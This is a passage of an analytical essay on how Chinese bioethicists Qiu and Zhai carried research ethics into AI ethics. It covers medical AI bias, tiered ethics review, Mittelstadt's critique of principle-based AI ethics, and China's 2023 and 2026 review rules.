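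A gap like this can arise because the training data contained few rural patients, because village clinics use older scanners, or because rural patients come in at a later stage of the disease. Developers can also deliberately build in unequal treatment. Zhang cites American research from 2020 on medical algorithms that adjusted their scores for race and often underestimated Black patients' risks, including their risk of dying from heart failure. More data would not have corrected those adjustments.

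Under the 2026 guidelines, researchers should test algorithms on different devices, in different hospitals and in different populations, and look for bias at each stage from data collection to evaluation. Wang Guoyu, a member of the committee that drafted the guidelines, told Science and Technology Daily that children, older people and patients with rare diseases need particular attention. Reporting results separately for each group would be the simplest way to make these tests useful.

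An algorithm can be worth using in a clinic even if it is less accurate for some patients than for others. If village doctors find only 60% of cases unaided and a model finds 80%, withholding the model until it reached 95% would leave their patients worse off. The clinic could also find more rural cases by lowering the model's cut-off score, but it would then send more healthy villagers on long and expensive trips to a city hospital.

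### Large hospitals and village clinics

The Chinese government has been strongly promoting medical AI. China Science Daily's *AI与伦理* ("AI and ethics", 2026) dates the current push to August 2025, when the State Council called for AI in assisted diagnosis and health management. In November, five government bodies, including the National Health Commission, issued more detailed guidance on AI in health care.

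The use of medical AI in China has lagged behind policy. Zhang Daqing, a historian of medicine at Peking University, told the newspaper that surveys show Chinese medical staff are well informed and hopeful about AI but don't use it much. He blamed immature technology, poor fit with clinical routines and unsettled risk controls. He also warned that the risks of medical AI largely follow existing inequalities. In this medical version of the digital divide discussed in the 2014 article, older people and those with few digital skills benefit less from the technology, are less able to spot its dangers and have little part in making the rules.

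Access also depends on cost and equipment. Liu Liu and colleagues (2025), in *医疗领域大模型伦理风险识别、治理及前瞻研究*, a study of the ethical risks of large medical models, suggest developing lightweight models for primary care. Smaller models can run on cheaper computers, which would help clinics that cannot afford powerful ones. But a clinic would still need a scanner, and a villager whose tumour the program finds would still have to reach a hospital that can remove it and pay for the operation.

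Zeng Dian, a former clinician who now does research at Tsinghua University, helped to organise a survey of doctors in high-, middle- and low-resource regions around the world. China Youth Daily's *AI时代，一位前医生重新思考医疗公平* (2026) reports her finding that AI can narrow the gap between doctors in high- and low-resource regions. But doctors in low-resource regions mostly accepted AI's output passively, and it was unclear whether they understood the reasoning or whether the advice suited local patients.

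Both findings can be true, as the invented model shows. Suppose that without AI, urban doctors find 90% of cases and village doctors find 60%. With AI, urban doctors catch half of the cases the model misses, which brings them to 97.5%, while village doctors accept every result and stay at the model's 80%. Both groups of patients are better off, and the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 17.5. But a rural patient's disease is now eight times as likely to be missed as an urban patient's, up from four times without AI. Whether AI has narrowed the difference therefore depends on the measure used.

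We can't tell from either measure whether patients live longer. Zeng herself says an accurate model does not necessarily improve anyone's health. She is still hopeful about community hospitals, where doctors often have less experience. She thinks many wrong diagnoses happen because the patient described the illness badly or the doctor failed to ask about something important, and that a program can catch such omissions.

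To keep doctors from passively accepting a program's diagnosis, Zeng proposes that the program show its evidence step by step, so that they can follow the diagnosis as it develops. She compares doctors to pilots, who leave most routine flying to the autopilot but must be able to take over in an emergency. Village doctors would therefore need training and regular practice as well as software, and Zeng considers a fair share of that training and practice part of medical equality.

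## From medical AI to the ethics of AI in general

Medical AI may have led Qiu and Zhai from bioethics to the ethics of AI in general. They knew medicine, hospitals were adopting AI, and diagnostic algorithms are a subject for both fields. If so, we would expect them to have written about medical AI first and then applied their conclusions to AI elsewhere.

Their publications do not follow that order. The 2014 article was about big data, and the 2019 comment in *Nature* responded to gene editing. At the research ethics forum that Jia wrote up, Qiu mentioned AI together with "other emerging technologies". Zhai (2023) returned to the governance of science and technology in *Chinese academic community speaks out on He Jiankui again*, again prompted by gene editing.

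These dates better fit a rival account, in which Qiu and Zhai came to AI through big data, gene editing and emerging technologies as a group. The evidence is strongest for gene editing, which prompted the comment, much of the forum and Zhai's 2023 article. Big data came first, but neither of them seems to have built on the 2014 article when they later spoke about AI. An early text on medical AI by either of them would make it plausible again that medical AI led them to the ethics of AI in general.

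In 2014 there was little research on the ethics of AI in medicine. Wang, Sun and Xu (2023), in *Development Trends of Ethical Research on Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, found that English-language papers on the subject began to increase quickly only that year, and that there were still just 34 in 2018. Junhua Zhu (2022), in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, searched leading Chinese journals for articles on AI ethics from 2011 to 2020. Of the 328 results, 289 were from 2020 and only three were from before 2019. Jia's write-up appeared in October 2020, but the speakers described a national ethics committee as still to come, so they probably met in 2019. Qiu's complaint that Chinese ethicists had neglected AI was therefore largely right when he made it, but the articles published in 2020 soon made it out of date.

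Medical AI could still be a logical link between the two fields, whichever direction Qiu and Zhai moved between them. Wang and colleagues treat the ethics of medical AI as a continuation of the ethics of medical big data and as a branch of AI ethics. They add that many of its principles come from traditional medical ethics and need to be re-examined now that machines take over part of the doctor's role.

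### The *Nature* comment of 2019

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to make them resistant to HIV. Lei, Zhai, Zhu Wei of Fudan University and Qiu responded in May 2019 with "Reboot ethics governance in China". According to Cohen (2019), in *Chinese bioethicists call for 'reboot' of biomedical regulation*, they blamed the country's research culture as well as He Jiankui. They said reviewers, employers and funders disproportionately rewarded researchers who could claim to be first. The four wanted severe penalties for breaking the rules, and oversight by the State Council, China's cabinet, instead of by a patchwork of ministries.

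Wang (2019), in *Nature Publish Commentary on the Ethics Governance of Science and Technology*, lists six proposals. The government should work with scientists and bioethicists to write ethical rules for new biotechnologies before anyone develops or uses them. A public national register should hold research plans, ethics approvals and details of the researchers. The National Health Commission should monitor every gene-editing centre and fertility clinic. The national academies should tell researchers and possible volunteers what the rules are, which would also make violations easier to spot. The remaining proposals are wider training in bioethics and action against discrimination towards disabled people.

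Scientific American's *China Needs Stronger Ethical Safeguards in Biomedicine* does not discuss AI. It calls for codes of conduct for gene editing, stem cells, mitochondrial transfer, neurotechnologies, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and animal-to-human transplants. Two of its points can be extended to AI. A public register would suit trials of medical AI, and the criticism of rewards for being first applies to AI companies at least as well as to geneticists.

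### Principles

Qiu keeps the principles of medical research and adds none specifically for AI. At the forum he took two from the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments that followed the trial of Nazi doctors: research must benefit society with as little risk as possible, and nobody may become a subject without informed and voluntary consent. He also rejected appeals to Chinese culture, as he had in his 2015 essay. He did so again in a reader's comment on The Hastings Center's *Is Chinese Bioethics Ready to Move Forward from the CRISPR Baby Scandal?*, an essay by Lei and the sociologist Joy Zhang. His comment objected to the phrase "Chinese bioethics" and asked whether there was also a Chinese physics.

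The duty to weigh benefits against risks applies to any technology, but the requirement of consent is harder to extend beyond medicine. A medical researcher can ask each volunteer and leave out those who refuse. A company that ranks news stories affects even people who never use its product, for instance by changing what their neighbours believe before an election, and it cannot leave them out. Qiu does not explain what should replace consent in such cases.

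Solidarity, which Qiu included in his 2001 list, might contribute more outside medicine than he has claimed. Citing earlier research, Junhua Zhu notes that AI guidelines around the world have converged on transparency, justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy but leave out solidarity and sustainability.

### Review before a project starts

Ethics review is the part of bioethics that Qiu and Zhai most clearly want to extend. Qiu told the forum that review boards grew out of the Nuremberg principles. He called for "ethical thinking ahead", including specific rules for each technology, so he was not proposing to apply hospital rules to AI unchanged.

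Zhai's main change concerns who does the reviewing. China Daily's *Ethics reviews need upgrade, experts say* reports that in February 2019 she supported several tiers of review but said that scientists had not agreed on them. By the time of the forum, she was describing risk-based tiers as government policy. She also wanted the ministries to close the gaps between their separate rules, and committee members to receive common national training.

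Tiered review should suit AI, because few hospital committees have a member who can examine a model. An expert quoted by China Daily said that He Jiankui had forged his approval from a local hospital, and national approval would have been harder to forge. But no tier of review stops a company that never applies, unless somebody checks whether it has.

A larger difference, according to Zeng Yi, the AI researcher at the forum, is that ethical guidelines in the life sciences cover how researchers conduct experiments, whereas AI needs regulation through its whole life cycle, including the finished products. A drug trial has a written plan and an end date, but users of a chatbot released for drafting letters may start asking it about chest pains, which no committee had considered. Qiu's example of organochlorine pesticides supports Zeng's point. Their damage became clear only after years of use,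 so thinking ahead has to be combined with monitoring after release.

### Responsibility and moral status

When something goes wrong, Qiu asks who else was responsible besides the person who did it. He told Cohen that He Jiankui "could not be the only person responsible" and wanted the government to investigate He's colleagues, collaborators in China and the United States, fertility clinic staff and any officials involved. This approach is useful for AI because many people contribute to it. But some of the people around He may have known what he was planning, and a wider investigation can expose them. It does not close the responsibility gap when nobody was at fault.

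A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. It need not be a moral agent. A newborn baby, for example, has moral status, but nobody can blame it for anything. Qiu and Zhai do not seem to have discussed the moral status of machines, although bioethicists have long argued about the moral status of embryos and animals.

Other Chinese writers have discussed whether AI could be a moral agent. In the 262 articles Junhua Zhu reviewed, threats to human agency, a category that includes this question, came third with 88 mentions, after privacy with 99 and equality with 95. Hou (2022), in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*, a survey of Chinese research on AI ethics, distinguishes authors who ask whether present AI is a subject from those who ask what would happen if future AI became one. Zeng belongs to the second group. In an interview that Junhua Zhu quotes, he said that AI might become self-conscious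 or a moral agent, and that today's human-centred principles would then be inappropriate. Luo and Li, in *The Possibility of Responsibility Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, go further and describe AI as developing from a tool into a collaborator and then into something close to a subject. Yet all their remedies, such as designing systems around human values and sharing governance among several parties, are duties for people.

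Medical AI is little help in deciding whether AI systems have interests of their own. A program that reads mammograms raises many questions about the patient's interests, but doctors can answer them without asking whether the program has any. Systems that hold long conversations or pursue goals for days give more reason to ask whether they have interests.

### Why medicine is the easy case

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, objects to modelling AI ethics on medical ethics. At least 84 initiatives had by then published principles for AI, and reviewers had found that many of them resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics. This agreement did little to reassure Mittelstadt, because he thought AI development lacked four things that make principles effective in medicine.

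Doctors and patients broadly share an aim, the patient's health. Doctors also have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first, whereas private developers owe such duties mainly to shareholders. Medicine has a long professional history in which scandals led to stricter norms, while AI developers come from many fields and may never learn whom their decisions affected.

The other two differences concern practice. Hospitals have committees, licensing boards and precedents for turning a principle into a decision about a case. A developer whose company has promised "fairness" has to work out what the word means, and people who all support fairness may disagree deeply about that. Medicine also has strong legal and professional means of holding people to account, while software engineering has no comparable licensing system.

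Much of this objection does not apply to medical AI because medicine already has these protections. Suppose a company sells a hospital and a life insurer the same model for predicting heart disease. The hospital's doctors must put the patient first, its ethics committee can refuse a trial, and a court can order compensation. The insurer has no duty to treat the customer and may profit by charging her more. Even if Qiu's principles work well in the hospital, this is weak evidence that they would restrain the insurer.

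Medicine may not be as easy as this suggests. Sparrow and Hatherley argue that enthusiasts for medical AI make implausible assumptions about the institutions and economics of health care. For example, enthusiasts expect AI to give doctors more time for what matters to patients, but a hospital under financial pressure could use that time to schedule more appointments.

The best reply to Mittelstadt is that medicine had to build its protections too. In the Tuskegee study, American researchers followed untreated syphilis in Black men for 40 years without telling them clearly what they had. The National Research Act of 1974 and the Belmont Report of 1978 were responses to such abuses. Mittelstadt himself accepts that a principled approach could count as a success if it led to regulation with clear fiduciary duties towards users and the people whose data AI systems process. Qiu and Zhai never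 relied on principles alone, since most of the *Nature* comment is about registers, monitoring and training. Qiu also accepts Mittelstadt's point that nobody can simply deduce practical rules from principles.

This reply works better for institutions than for aims. Legislators can create a duty to put someone first, but they have to decide whom. A doctor usually treats one patient at a time, whereas a bank's credit-scoring program affects applicants, existing borrowers and savers, whose interests may conflict. Public health ethics is more useful here than bedside ethics, because health officials often have to weigh groups against each other, as when they decide who gets a scarce vaccine.

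Ji (2024) argues that ethics review of medical research now faces problems similar to those of public health ethics. The research is more complex and involves more disciplines, and biology and information technology are changing whole societies as well as individual lives. Ji concludes that review models built on traditional bioethics need adjusting. Ji also recommends that research teams and institutions consider virtue ethics, which focuses on good character, and that sociologists and policymakers join researchers and philosophers in governing research.

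If Ji is right, hospital review needs repair even in medicine, which is a reason not to copy it unchanged for AI. Virtue might help with the committees Qiu criticised for ticking off procedures, but it is less promising as protection against companies. Mittelstadt points out that developers who put the public first may suffer serious personal consequences, and he thinks it unacceptable for the people affected to have to rely on developers' convictions.

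### China's rules of 2023 and 2026

The Chinese government has brought medicine and AI under one system of ethics review. Universities, laboratories and other institutions review their own research, and the science ministry oversees the system, according to *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A draft that CSET also translated made "ethics first" a basic requirement. In *"Ethics first" reform for medical research in China*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) present this policy as part of a move, after the case of the gene-edited babies, from reacting to scandals to preventing them.

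Nobody has documented that officials took "ethics first" from Qiu's "ethical thinking ahead", though the phrases sound alike. There is stronger evidence that Qiu and his colleagues influenced health regulation. Qiu told Cohen that health officials had in many cases accepted their suggestions on drafting or revising rules, and Lei advised on the 2023 rules for medical research. In AI ethics, Junhua Zhu gives four examples of influential Chinese scholars, including Zeng but not Qiu or Zhai, and finds that most of their concerns made their way into national guidelines.

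The 2023 rules for medical research extend ethics review to health records and other data, and require institutions to fund their ethics committees properly. Joy Zhang and Lei welcomed these changes in their essay for The Hastings Center but found gaps. Researchers must enter their projects in a national database, but no authority has to approve the entry, so the system is less strict than the register proposed in *Nature*. The rules also allow exemptions for research on anonymised data.

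This exemption shows the limits of a system designed around research subjects. A developer might train a diagnostic algorithm on anonymised scans without any ethics review. That is reasonable if only the people in the scans are at risk, but the algorithm's mistakes will affect later patients, who were never research subjects.

The AI measures of 2026 focus more on those later patients. They build on general trial rules for technology ethics review from September 2023, according to China Daily's *Ethical oversight aims at AI for common good* (2026). Reviewers must consider human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. Well-being and fairness are close to Qiu's principles of benefit and justice, and privacy comes under respect for persons. Controllability and transparency have no direct counterpart in his lists.

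The measures single out three kinds of system: those that combine humans and machines and influence behaviour, emotions or health; those that can shape public opinion; and highly autonomous systems that make decisions where health or safety is at risk. A program that only advises a radiologist may not count as highly autonomous. Zhou and Sun (2022) report in *How China regulates ethical issues in 'AI+life science'* that Chinese rules already forbid AI to diagnose or prescribe by itself in online health care.

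Zhou and Sun also doubted whether committees made up mostly of health professionals could review AI. An October 2025 article in the Xinmin Evening News, published before the final measures, describes provisions that address this. Under these provisions, institutions with the means should set up committees that include experts in AI, its applications, ethics and law. Developers should keep logs of data, algorithms and models so that investigators can trace a fault to a particular stage and identify who was responsible for it, such as the person who chose the training data, although the logs cannot show whether that person could have known better.

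The final measures provide for general, simplified, expert and emergency procedures, which look much like the graded review Zhai supports. But a committee that reviews its own company's product may be under pressure to approve it. Qiu told the forum that some people had evaded the health ministry's review rules because of conflicts of interest, and he wanted the government to revoke policies that only encourage scientists to make money. China Daily presents the AI measures as a way to promote innovation and lower companies' compliance costs as well as control risks. The measures supply some of the procedures and accountability that Mittelstadt found missing, but they do not appear to oblige a company to put the people its system affects before its shareholders.
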